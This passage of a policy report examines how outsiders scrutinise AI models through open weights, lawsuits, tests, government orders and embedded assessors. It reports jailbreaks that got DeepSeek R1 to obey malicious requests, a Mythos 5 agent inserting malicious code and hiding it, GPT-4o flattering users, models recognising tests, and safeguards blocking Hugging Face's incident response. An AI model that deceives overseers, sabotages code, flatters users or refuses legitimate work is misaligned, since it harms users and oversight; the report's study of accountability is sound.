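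American courts have been less receptive. In 2025 judges ruled that Meta and Anthropic could train models on books under the fair use doctrine, which permits some copying without the owner's consent, though both rulings had limits. According to Ahmed and colleagues, both judges noted that the authors who sued had brought no compelling evidence that the models could reproduce their works. Measurements from the weights would have helped some of these authors and hurt others. No model that Cooper and colleagues tested had memorised even 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised most of *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates, another plaintiff against Meta. Cooper and colleagues conclude that class actions are a poor way to bring such claims, since a finding about one author's book is weak evidence about another's. According to MediaPost's *Authors Seek To Appeal Pro-Meta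 Ruling Over AI Training* (2026), Coates and others asked the judge in June for permission to appeal.

Later plaintiffs have made more use of Llama's output. Five publishers and the novelist Scott Turow sued Meta and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in May 2026 (Associated Press, 2026). They allege that Llama produces scientific papers, replacement textbook chapters and other substitutes for their works. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reads this as an attempt to supply the evidence of lost sales missing from the earlier case against Meta. The plaintiffs also want the court to order the destruction of all infringing copies that the defendants possess or control, according to the Association of American Publishers. Even if the court treated Llama's weights as such a copy, the order would not cover copies that other people have downloaded.

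Lawsuits can also force developers to disclose information that weights don't contain. In a California case, Meta named only nine magazine issues, spread over 17 years, as training material. The judge said the idea that it had used no others "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. An outsider with the weights could look for memorised articles, but would learn nothing about any magazines Meta used that the model did not memorise.

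Courts disagree on whether the weights themselves count as a copy of a memorised work. The Munich court decided that they did in OpenAI's case, while an English court decided the opposite about Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights are public. Lemley and Cooper write that American courts have not yet faced the question, and they expect courts to find a copy in a model only if people can extract the work easily. Lemley has represented Meta and other AI companies in copyright cases, though he had no clients as of July 2026.

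Whether a model's weights count as a copy of a book matters most to developers who publish weights. Cooper and colleagues conservatively assume that people have downloaded Llama 3.1 70B a million times. If its weights are a copy of the Harry Potter novel, a court could treat each download as the distribution of another copy. A closed developer does not distribute its weights. Cooper and colleagues see no good policy reason to treat open models more harshly, but they would not protect developers who made choices known to increase memorisation, such as deliberately duplicating certain books in the training data. Copyright law could therefore discourage open release, partly because publishing the weights lets plaintiffs measure what a model has memorised.

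### DeepSeek's models, censorship and safety

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, users noticed that it avoided subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. Promptfoo, an American company that makes testing software, sent the model 1,360 prompts on topics that are sensitive in China, and it refused about 85% of them. This test required no special access, but a refusal in a chat application can come from a separate filter, so testers needed the weights to find out how much of the censorship was in the model itself.

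CrowdStrike, an American security company, ran DeepSeek's R1 from its published weights. It asked the model to write computer programs and added irrelevant political details to some prompts. R1 wrote code with serious security flaws in 19% of cases without such details, and in 27% when the prompt said the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike suggested that this might be a side effect of training the model to follow the Chinese government's line. Outsiders could not confirm that explanation from the weights without the training data, which DeepSeek had not published.

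CAISI, the American government's testing centre, used downloaded weights to evaluate several DeepSeek models in September 2025. When testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, a version of R1 from May complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many false or misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI abroad, so it had an interest in the result. Since the weights are public, anyone who suspects bias can repeat the tests.

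DeepSeek seems not to have answered CAISI in public. But when *Nature* published a paper on R1 that same month, the company added details of its safety tests in response to the reviewers. It rated the model itself as moderately safe, similar to a 2024 version of GPT-4o, and safer when combined with the company's own filters. The reviewers could ask for this because DeepSeek wanted the paper published, while CAISI had nothing comparable to offer or withhold.

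DeepSeek's models continued to censor political topics. A pseudonymous developer who tests models' willingness to discuss controversial subjects found the May 2025 version of R1 more restrictive about criticism of the Chinese government than earlier DeepSeek models. Chinese rules require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", so DeepSeek answers to an authority for what its models say about Tiananmen. That authority wants the censorship, and foreign testers' findings, however thorough, do not change its position.

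Because DeepSeek R1's weights were open, the American search company Perplexity was able to correct the model's censorship. In February 2025 it released R1 1776, a version fine-tuned to answer questions on about 300 censored topics. The correction did not help people who used DeepSeek's own application or an unmodified copy. Tse and colleagues note that safety fixes to open models help only where downstream developers adopt them.

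The first official action against DeepSeek in Europe concerned its chatbot service, not its weights. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked the company how the chatbot handled personal data, called the answer completely insufficient, and ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. The authority could act because DeepSeek ran a service for people in Italy, but it could not have done much about a DeepSeek model running on somebody's own computer.

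### Checking which model a host really runs

Many people use open-weight models through hosting companies, which run the models on their own servers and charge for each request. A host can save money by compressing the model or substituting a smaller one, and a customer who sees only the replies may not notice. Because the weights are public, testers can run the original model themselves and compare its replies with the host's.

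*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a way to check whether a hosted model behaves like the published weights. The tester sends the same prompts many times to the hosted model and to a copy she runs herself. Because a model's replies vary from one attempt to the next, she measures how similar the replies are within each set and between the two sets, and checks whether the sets differ by more than chance would explain. With about ten replies per prompt, the test usually detected the kinds of alteration the researchers tried. In the summer of 2024, they applied it to 31 hosted versions of four Llama models, and 11 behaved differently from the weights Meta had published.

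A difference does not prove fraud, since the host may have compressed the model openly or made a software mistake. In August 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis ran the same mathematics questions on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b at several hosts. The best hosts scored about 93% and Microsoft's service about 80%. A Microsoft engineer said that the service had been using outdated software that ignored customers' instructions on how long the model should reason, and that the company had fixed it. The test led to an explanation and a correction within days, though no law required either.

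Customers blamed the Chinese developer Moonshot's model for errors made by other companies hosting it. In the autumn of 2025, Moonshot therefore published a tool that compares how reliably different hosts run Kimi K2 when the model has to operate other software. The tool uses Moonshot's own service as the reference, and outsiders have to trust that this service runs the model correctly unless they run the weights themselves.

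In these cases, the accountable company is the host. Outsiders cannot run the same test on a closed model because its provider holds the only reference copy. They can show that the model's replies have changed, but not that the provider is running something other than what it advertised. Even with open weights, a dishonest host could recognise test prompts and use the full model only for those, so testing works better with prompts that look like ordinary traffic.

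### Published code that leads to withheld models

Publishing part of a system may show outsiders that it makes a decision without showing how. In 2023, the social network X published much of the code that selects posts for users' timelines, and it updated the code in 2025. The company said at the first release that outsiders could now work out fairly accurately what users would probably see. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined how far an outside audit of the code could get. The repository has about 615,000 lines, so they started from the finished timeline and traced each decision back to whatever produced it. They set aside code the timeline no longer uses.

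They found 13 places where working code depends on something that X has not published. For example, the code scores each post by combining predictions of how likely a user is to like, reply to or repost it, but X has not published the models that make these predictions. It has also left out the real values of the 30 multipliers that decide how much each reaction counts, which are all set to zero in the public code. An outsider can see that the code allows X to reward replies more than likes, but can't tell whether X does so.

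The 2025 update added Grok, a language model from X's sister company xAI, and made the system harder to inspect. The public code includes filters that can remove posts Grok has labelled as spam, gore, adult content or violence, but it omits Grok's instructions and the definitions of its labels. Grok can also label a post's political leaning. According to a comment in the code, X uses this label only for statistics. The published code does not use it to rank posts. But the code can record how many left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral posts each user has seen, and outsiders can't tell whether X has turned this on or what it does with the records.

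A partial release can also mislead people. In 2023 X's code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. Those multipliers no longer affect the timeline, although an author's subscription status is still an input to the withheld ranking model. The repository also contains code that the timeline no longer uses, and that code has 36 references to missing settings. Bekavac and Mayer write that they would have reported mechanisms X had abandoned if they had not checked which code was still in use.

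The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 over the design of its paid checkmark, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data, but not over ranking. Bekavac and Mayer's audit may matter more for future cases, because it lists each item the auditors lacked and the question that item would answer. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request non-public data from large platforms, and a precise request is harder to dismiss than a general complaint about secrecy. The audit appeared in November 2026, so it is too early to know whether anyone will get the answers.

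### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the closed model that most people used in ChatGPT. Within days, users were posting examples of extreme flattery, in which ChatGPT praised absurd business plans and congratulated a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication. On 28 April OpenAI began rolling back to an earlier version. These users had access only to the chat interface, and their reports led OpenAI to correct the model for everyone in less than a week.

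OpenAI also explained what had gone wrong, in two public statements. It had begun training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another part of the training that had limited flattery. Some of its testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update because its test results looked good. None of those tests covered sycophancy. OpenAI promised to add tests for it and to treat such problems as a reason to block a release. Outsiders could not have learned this history from the weights, so they had to rely on OpenAI's account.

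The withdrawal is the strongest case for closed models in the debate over correcting models after release. Casper and colleagues contrast it with OpenAI's release of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than three million times a month, which OpenAI could not have recalled if a similar fault had emerged.

This fault was unusually easy to catch and correct, though, because it was obvious in ordinary conversation, hundreds of millions of people used the product, and OpenAI had an earlier version ready to restore. A model that flattered only a small group of users, or misled them in ways they could not notice, would not have caused such an outcry. OpenAI also chose its own remedy, and no authority checked whether the restored version was much better.

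Outside pressure later became more formal. Several families have sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o's tendency to agree with users contributed to suicides. These lawsuits concern the model's design in general, not only the withdrawn update. In December 2025, a large group of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI and other companies about sycophantic and delusional replies. Among other things, they asked the companies to let independent groups test models before release and publish the results without seeking the companies' approval. The letter is not binding, but the attorneys general can sue.

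### Many possible inspectors and few actual ones

Advocates of open release often borrow an argument from open-source software. In the late 1990s the programmer Eric Raymond wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", meaning that if enough people look at the code, somebody will find and understand any error. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to AI, reporting that a meeting of more than 45 experts, organised by Mozilla and Columbia University, concluded that openness can improve safety by allowing independent scrutiny. The paper also cites the American cybersecurity agency's view that publishing security tools has helped defenders more than attackers. But that view concerns people who use the tools, and is little evidence of how many people examine them for faults.

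Publication doesn't guarantee scrutiny. In 2012 a programmer introduced an error into OpenSSL, free software that protected a large share of the world's web traffic. The error, later known as Heartbleed, let attackers read passwords and other secrets from a server's memory. Anyone could read the code, yet nobody reported the error for two years. Very few people had the time or money to check it. At that time the project received about $2,000 a year in donations and had one full-time developer.

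AI models may attract even fewer inspectors for their size, because nobody can find a fault in one by reading its billions of numbers. An inspector has to think of a question, design a test and pay for the computing. The experiments by Cooper and colleagues took the equivalent of 394 days on one graphics processor. At the same rate, testing all the books in Books3 would take more than a thousand years of processor time. Most people who download a model never test it, so the number of downloads is a poor measure of how closely people have examined it.

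Bekavac and Mayer cite a 2025 review of 176 algorithm audits, only one of which inspected source code. Companies rarely publish such code, so this is limited evidence that researchers lack interest in it. X's repository is better evidence. Bloggers studied it soon after the first release in 2023, and some used it to advise people on how to reach a larger audience. But Bekavac and Mayer found no earlier scholarly analysis of the 2025 Grok code, although anyone could have downloaded it.

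The cases that become known are a biased sample. Researchers choose famous models and faults they expect to find, and journals and newspapers prefer positive results. Harry Potter was a natural choice because copies and quotations are all over the internet, which makes memorisation more likely. Someone who read only the headline result would think that models memorise most books. Cooper and colleagues reduced this problem by picking 100 of their 200 books at random and publishing the results for every book, including the many the models had hardly memorised. Few outside investigations of AI models do anything similar, so the successful ones can't show how many faults remain undiscovered, or how often a developer ignored a finding that never reached the news.

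If so few people inspect models, a government might conclude that it could restrict public release and give access only to a handful of known experts. That would preserve studies such as those on memorised books, which were done by researchers at leading universities, but it would be less likely to preserve accidental discoveries. In 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logging in to a computer was taking half a second longer than it should. He traced the delay to XZ Utils, a widely used open-source compression tool, where someone had hidden a back door. Freund worked on databases and had no particular responsibility for that software, so he would probably not have been on a list of approved inspectors.

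## What happened when models were withheld, restricted or withdrawn

The most direct way to learn how a restriction affects outside scrutiny is to compare access and research before and after it takes effect. That comparison isn't possible for California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, or for MONITOR, SAFE and FRONTIER, which are still proposals. A bill can also change companies' behaviour before it passes. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 in July 2024, while SB 1047 was going through the Legislature, but the model fell below the bill's threshold, so its release is only weak evidence that the bill didn't deter companies.

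Companies and governments have restricted access to models for other reasons, though, and five episodes come closest to a test.

| Episode | Restriction | Stated reason | Who lost access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta in the EU, announced July 2024 | No licence for multimodal Llama models | Unpredictable regulation, chiefly of personal data | People and companies based in the EU |
| Tencent, from 2024 | Licences that exclude the EU, Britain and South Korea | None in the licences | People and companies there |
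| Meta, from April 2026 | Best models offered without weights | Security and performance (for Muse Wonder) | Everyone outside Meta |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June to 1 July 2026 | Service suspended | National security | All customers |
| GPT-5.6, June and July 2026 | Limited preview | Cybersecurity | Everyone the government had not approved |

### Licences that leave out Europe

In July 2024 Meta said that it would soon release a multimodal Llama model, one that can interpret images as well as text, but not in the EU. It blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". According to Axios' *Scoop* (2024), its complaint was about the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, rather than the AI Act, which came into force two weeks later. Meta had announced in May that it would train models on public Facebook and Instagram posts, and had sent EU users more than two billion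 notices telling them how to opt out. In June regulators ordered it to pause, and then sent it dozens of questions.

Meta's other decisions that summer fit this account. It kept offering text-only models in the EU, including the largest version of Llama 3.1, which exceeded the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, while withholding smaller image models. It also planned to release the image models in Britain, which has a nearly identical data protection law, because it found British regulators more predictable. Its objection was therefore to how EU regulators applied the law. Withholding a popular product also put pressure on those regulators, which may have been part of Meta's motive.

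Meta released Llama 3.2's image models in September 2024. Its terms gave no rights to them to individuals domiciled in the EU or companies based there, though people in the EU could use products that others had built with them. Llama 4 followed in April 2025 with the same exclusion, which covered the whole family because every Llama 4 model can interpret images. Llama 4 was in effect a closed model for EU-based researchers who obeyed the terms, because they could send prompts to someone else's service but couldn't inspect or fine-tune the weights.

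Many Europeans could get the weights despite the licence's exclusion. Meta made people apply for the official files, but other users soon reposted copies that anyone could download. Özcan and colleagues doubt that such licence terms can be enforced, and cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit ban. Universities are probably easier to deter than armies, so the exclusion presumably stopped some European researchers from using the models, but nobody seems to have measured how many.

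The effect of Meta's EU exclusion on research could be measured by comparing papers from Britain and the EU. Researchers in both places could use Meta's text models, but only those in Britain had a licence for the image models. Suppose EU institutions published five times as many papers as British ones on the text models, but only twice as many on the image models. That drop in the ratio would suggest that the exclusion reduced research on the image models, and neither the EU's larger size nor Llama's falling popularity could explain it. Even a large drop might not mean less research overall, since Alibaba and Mistral had both published image-reading models shortly before Llama 3.2, and laboratories could have used those unless they wanted to examine Meta's model itself.

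Tencent, the Chinese company behind WeChat, has set stricter terms. Its licences for HunyuanVideo, a video generator from December 2024, and Hunyuan-A13B, a language model from June 2025, do not apply in the EU, Britain or South Korea, and they forbid using the models' output there. The licences don't cite any law as the reason. The AI Act can't fully explain the exclusion, because Britain has no equivalent and South Korea had not yet passed its own AI law when HunyuanVideo appeared. All three places have strict data protection laws, so Tencent may have shared Meta's worry, but this is a guess.

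### Meta stops publishing its best models

In April 2026, Meta offered Muse Spark only through an API, withholding its newest model's weights from researchers everywhere. This affected Europeans least, because they already had no licence for Llama 4.

The timing allows for a legal explanation, because the EU's duties had begun in August 2025 and California's in January 2026. But both laws also cover closed models, so Meta couldn't avoid them by keeping its weights private. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) links Meta's refusal in September to say whether it would open Muse Spark 1.3 to the AI Act's open-source exemption, which doesn't cover the most advanced models. That is a poor reason to close a model, because closed models don't get the exemption either and Meta's Llama licences had never qualified for it. The duty to test safeguards against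 tampering is a more likely deterrent to open release, because it is harder to satisfy with public weights.

Meta's change of business explains more. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended open release partly by saying that Meta did not make its money from selling access to models. Llama 4 then fell short of expectations, and Meta built a new AI division under Alexandr Wang. By July 2026 it was offering Muse Spark 1.1 to the public through an API. A company that charges for access has a reason to withhold the weights, whatever the law requires. Zuckerberg had also cited safety concerns in July 2025, when he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly.

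Meta then partly reversed course on 15 October 2026, when it published the weights of an 816-billion-parameter model. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) presents the model as built for coding and agents. According to Chen's *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (2026), Meta gave the model extra safety training and said that it met the company's internal risk thresholds. The timing fits poorly with the explanation that European law had driven Meta to close its models, because the Commission had gained the power to impose fines only two months earlier.

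Meta still keeps its more advanced model, Muse Wonder, proprietary. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Wang cited security and performance. "Security" could mean fear of misuse, liability or competitors, so it's unclear from this explanation whether regulation played a part.

Outsiders can again examine a recent Meta model, but not Meta's best one. Muse Spark Open is probably version 1.2, whose weights Meta was planning to release in August. Meta had already brought out version 1.3 by early September. In Mistral's chart, Muse Spark Open scores 6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 41% for Mistral's Large 4. Mistral is a competitor and chose the test, but even a fairer comparison would not show how well findings about Muse Spark Open apply to Muse Wonder.

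### Mistral Large 4 under the AI Act

Mistral published the weights of Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters, on 29 October 2026. By then the EU's duties had applied for more than a year. Whether the strictest of them cover Large 4 depends on how much computing went into it, which can be estimated from the hardware. Mistral says that it used 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, and Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reports that training took roughly two months, or 5.2 million seconds. Each chip can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision commonly used for training. At full speed they would have performed

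3,800 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 5.2 × 10⁶ ≈ 4.9 × 10²⁵ operations.

Chips never run at full speed throughout training, but they needed to average only about a fifth of full speed to pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, and large training runs usually average more. Large 4 is therefore probably a systemic-risk model under the AI Act, which would rule out the open-source exemption, although it falls well below the American thresholds. Franzen reported before the release that Mistral planned to use a custom licence. If that licence restricts who may use the model, it would rule out the exemption too.

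Mistral published one of the largest open-weight models despite being subject to some of the AI Act's heaviest duties. Those duties may have affected when it released the model or what it changed first. Mistral offered the model through an API for about three weeks before releasing the weights. During that time, it gave security specialists, selected partners and state authorities a version with fewer restrictions and stronger hacking abilities so they could look for dangers. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that Mistral described its early testers only as governments and enterprises.

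This is more testing than Mistral used to report. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues criticised Mistral for publishing only a framework for filtering users' inputs, with no further tests of what its models could do. The AI Act's duties began the following month and may explain some of the improvement. But Large 4 is also much better at hacking than Mistral's earlier models, and Mistral sells it to security teams, who would want it tested even if the law didn't require it.

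Mistral published many test results along with the weights, including a 96.6% average refusal rate on malicious cyber requests. Anyone with enough computing power can now check that figure and measure how far it falls after fine-tuning.

Mistral has been much less open about its training data. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report*, part of the 2025 transparency index, gives the company no points for disclosing how it acquires data and quotes its policy of not communicating about its training datasets. Liesenfeld (2025), writing for the European Open Source AI Index, made a similar complaint about the previous model, Large 3. He argued that without documented data nobody can truly evaluate a model's performance or test whether it complies with the law. That goes too far, because the study of memorised books measured copying from the weights alone. But he is right that weights are a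 poor substitute for records. The AI Act requires Mistral to publish a summary of the training data for Large 4, so the law may give outsiders some information the company has preferred to keep private.

Mistral is unusual among developers. It is based in France, so it can't avoid EU law by leaving Europe out of its licences, and it sells models that customers can run themselves as an alternative to American suppliers. Its decision shows that a company with strong reasons to publish can bear the duties. OpenAI, which has fewer such reasons, released gpt-oss three days after the duties began, but that model was probably too small to count as a systemic risk.

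Mistral released the weights of Large 3 in December 2025 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence (Mistral, 2025), and deprecated its own hosted version on 31 October 2026. Researchers who have a copy of the weights can still repeat their experiments, which they couldn't do if the model were closed.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A government can cut off outside access to a closed model within hours, as the US government did in June 2026. Anthropic had just released Mythos 5 to selected users only, because of its hacking abilities, and Fable 5, a version with stronger safeguards, to the public. Three days later, the government forced the company to disable both in a dispute over a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards (Stan, 2026, *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

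According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June and cited national security without giving details. It barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 inside or outside the United States. The order did not demand a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out, but Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to make sure it complied. Its other models stayed available.

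Anthropic understood that somebody had shown the government a jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said the method had revealed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. The company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute. The government's evidence is not public, so Anthropic's account is hard to check.

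In one respect this was very fast accountability, because the developer lost the use of its best product within days of the launch after somebody reported a possible fault. But the suspension also stopped independent researchers from testing whether the fault was serious. If the weights had been public, they could have tried the method and compared Fable with other models. Without such tests, the public could only weigh an unexplained order against the account of the company that stood to lose from it.

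Fable was available again worldwide on 1 July, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale* (Schenck, 2026). Nobody seems to have published a count of the research projects that the 19-day suspension interrupted, but it probably did little lasting damage. The models had been out for only three days, so few projects could have depended on them, and researchers could still use older Claude models. According to MacCarthy, the UK's AISI, which had helped to test Fable's safeguards before launch, later reported that an agent running on Mythos 5 had tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and then hide what it had done. The suspension may have delayed some work of this kind but did not end it.

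A simple before-and-after comparison would not isolate the order's effect either, because researchers' access was already changing for a different reason. The day before the order arrived, Dent (2026) reported in *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* that Anthropic had reversed one of its own policies.

The next such order could affect researchers more unequally. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's client note, advises companies to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality. With such controls in June, Anthropic might have kept Fable running for Americans and cut off everyone else. The order's wording covered AISI's British staff, who are among the most capable outside examiners of Anthropic's models.

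Mistral has used the episode to sell Large 4. Its vice president of science, Pierre Stock, argues that nobody can cut off access to a model once its weights are public (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). This is true for people who already have a copy and can run it on their own machines, but those who rely on a hosting company could still lose access if a government banned hosting.

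Providers can also block an investigation without a government order. In July OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face's servers during a test. Nolan reports that Hugging Face's team tried to respond with Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, but the models' safeguards blocked much of the work. The team switched to an open-weight model from China's Z.ai. That model helped the team deal with damage done by another company's model, a benefit that studies of how people examine open models would not capture.

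### GPT-5.6 and approval by customer

A government request also delayed the public release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff on 24 June that officials wanted the model to go first to a short list of trusted partners, and that the government would approve access "customer by customer" during the preview. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*, traces the request to talks with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology. By 8 July the administration had cleared a broad launch.

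The two-week delay was short, and outsiders lost no access they already had. How customers are approved matters more for scrutiny. A list of customers whom officials consider trustworthy is unlikely to include journalists or campaign groups, and a researcher who has criticised the government might hesitate to apply. If previews became longer, the first independent findings about each new model would come from people the government had chosen.

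It isn't clear how often this will happen. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had still not published its framework for reviewing models. He could not tell which models it covers or whether it prevents companies from sharing them with foreign governments. A ban on sharing could keep AISI from testing American models before launch, which would reduce scrutiny more than a fortnight's delay would.

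### From legal duty to lost scrutiny

Meta's exclusion of the EU is the best example of regulation leading a company to withhold weights. But the GDPR regulates personal data, and developers have to obey it whether or not they publish their models. Apple kept its closed Apple Intelligence features out of the EU the same summer and also blamed European rules. The Meta episode is therefore evidence that legal uncertainty can keep AI products out of a market, but much weaker evidence about the effects of rules aimed at open weights.

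The American interventions cut off access quickly and completely, but the models were closed. They weaken a common argument for restricting open release, that API access is enough for researchers, because a government or a developer can switch that access off. They don't show what would happen if the law discouraged publishing weights.

Nobody has measured how much research outsiders were unable to do in any of these episodes. Counting papers would probably not show the loss for June 2026, because papers take months to write and publish, and a 19-day gap would be too short to detect. A survey of people who had Fable accounts that month could reveal more, particularly if it asked which tests they abandoned and which they only postponed. Without such evidence, nobody can say whether Anthropic, OpenAI or Meta were held less accountable as a result.

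August 2027 may provide a better test, because general-purpose models released before the AI Act's duties began must comply by then. Developers could supply the missing documents, take down their official copies of old models, or add clauses that exclude the EU. If several withdrew models or excluded the EU and cited the Act as the reason, that would be the first direct evidence that its duties reduce access to open weights.

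## Access granted by developers as a substitute for public weights

People who favour restricting open release often argue that outsiders don't need public weights if developers let qualified people examine their models privately. Developers have offered such access in several forms for years, and since September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI have also agreed to let outside assessors work inside their companies. Assessors have learned things there that nobody could learn from weights, but the companies still control much of what the public can read.

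### Supervised access, researcher programmes and safe harbours

Structured access lets outsiders use a model in controlled ways while the developer keeps the weights. A simple form is an API that returns output probabilities. In a deeper form, a researcher might run her own code on the weights inside the developer's computers and take away only results the developer has checked. Some statistical offices similarly let approved researchers analyse census records in a secure room but not copy them. In 2023, Bucknall and Trager proposed that developers build research APIs that would let academics see more of a model's outputs and fine-tune it.

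Shallow forms of access are common, but developers give deeper access only to chosen partners. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving outside testers early versions of its models and versions with fewer safeguards. Several organisations could also read the models' raw written reasoning. In early 2026, a group of developers gave even deeper access to METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each developer shared its most capable internal models and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public facts could go into its public report.

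Researcher programmes reach more people but offer them less. OpenAI and Anthropic have both given accepted applicants free API credit, up to $1,000 in OpenAI's case. At the price in the letting example, $1,000 pays for a million queries, which is ample for a test of bias. But the credit mostly saves researchers money on access they could have bought, and the company decides who gets it.

Testers also risk losing their accounts. Companies' terms of service often forbid attempts to defeat a model's safeguards, which is what many safety tests involve. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers promise not to sue people who test in good faith and report faults responsibly, and not to suspend their accounts. To stop abusers from exploiting the protection against suspension, an independent body could vet testers in advance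 or review suspensions afterwards.

The safe harbour has been only partly adopted. The EU's Code of Practice comes closest. Its signatories promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who follow certain rules, and they can't normally delay publication of findings by more than 30 business days. But the promise covers evaluators the company has accepted, so someone testing through an ordinary account may get no protection. In the United States, the Copyright Office declined in October 2024 to support exempting AI testers from the law against breaking digital locks, partly because it thought most of the testers' difficulties came from companies' account rules. California's SB 53 protects employees who report dangers, but not outside testers.

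Someone who has downloaded a model needs less protection because the developer has no account to suspend, though the licence may still be a concern.

### Assessors inside the company

Access for chosen partners used to come with strict limits on what they could publish. The contract terms that OpenAI released in November 2025 required testers to sign non-disclosure agreements and get written approval before publishing. Results from unreleased models and the terms of the agreement were both treated as confidential. If a tester published nothing, the public couldn't tell whether the tester had found nothing or OpenAI had refused permission.

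The argument for letting assessors work inside a company is that they can't find some problems by examining a finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing shortly before release is not enough. A model can do serious harm while the company is still using it internally. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs. And a model may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Published weights don't help with the first two problems, because they are released too late and contain no record of how the company works.

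In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same on 12 September. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) describes as a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The Accord is voluntary, whereas some of the bills in Congress would require independent verification.

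Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR this access. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto their publications, but it can require redactions. The company also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which get less access and narrower rights to publish. Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors.

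OpenAI announced its own agreements on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They cover four organisations with different tasks:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Within that run, METR sets its own priorities. The two have also preliminarily agreed on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, after a recent stress test.
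- Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, will judge how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating.
- Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse models' internal activity during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

The terms differ even between assessors at the same company.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
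|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves each person |
| How long | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| What the assessor may see | Internal tools and information, much as an employee would | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, at least one unreleased, and selected internal tests |
| What the company can keep out of the report | Non-public information | Confidential information, and what staff say unless OpenAI confirms it | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |

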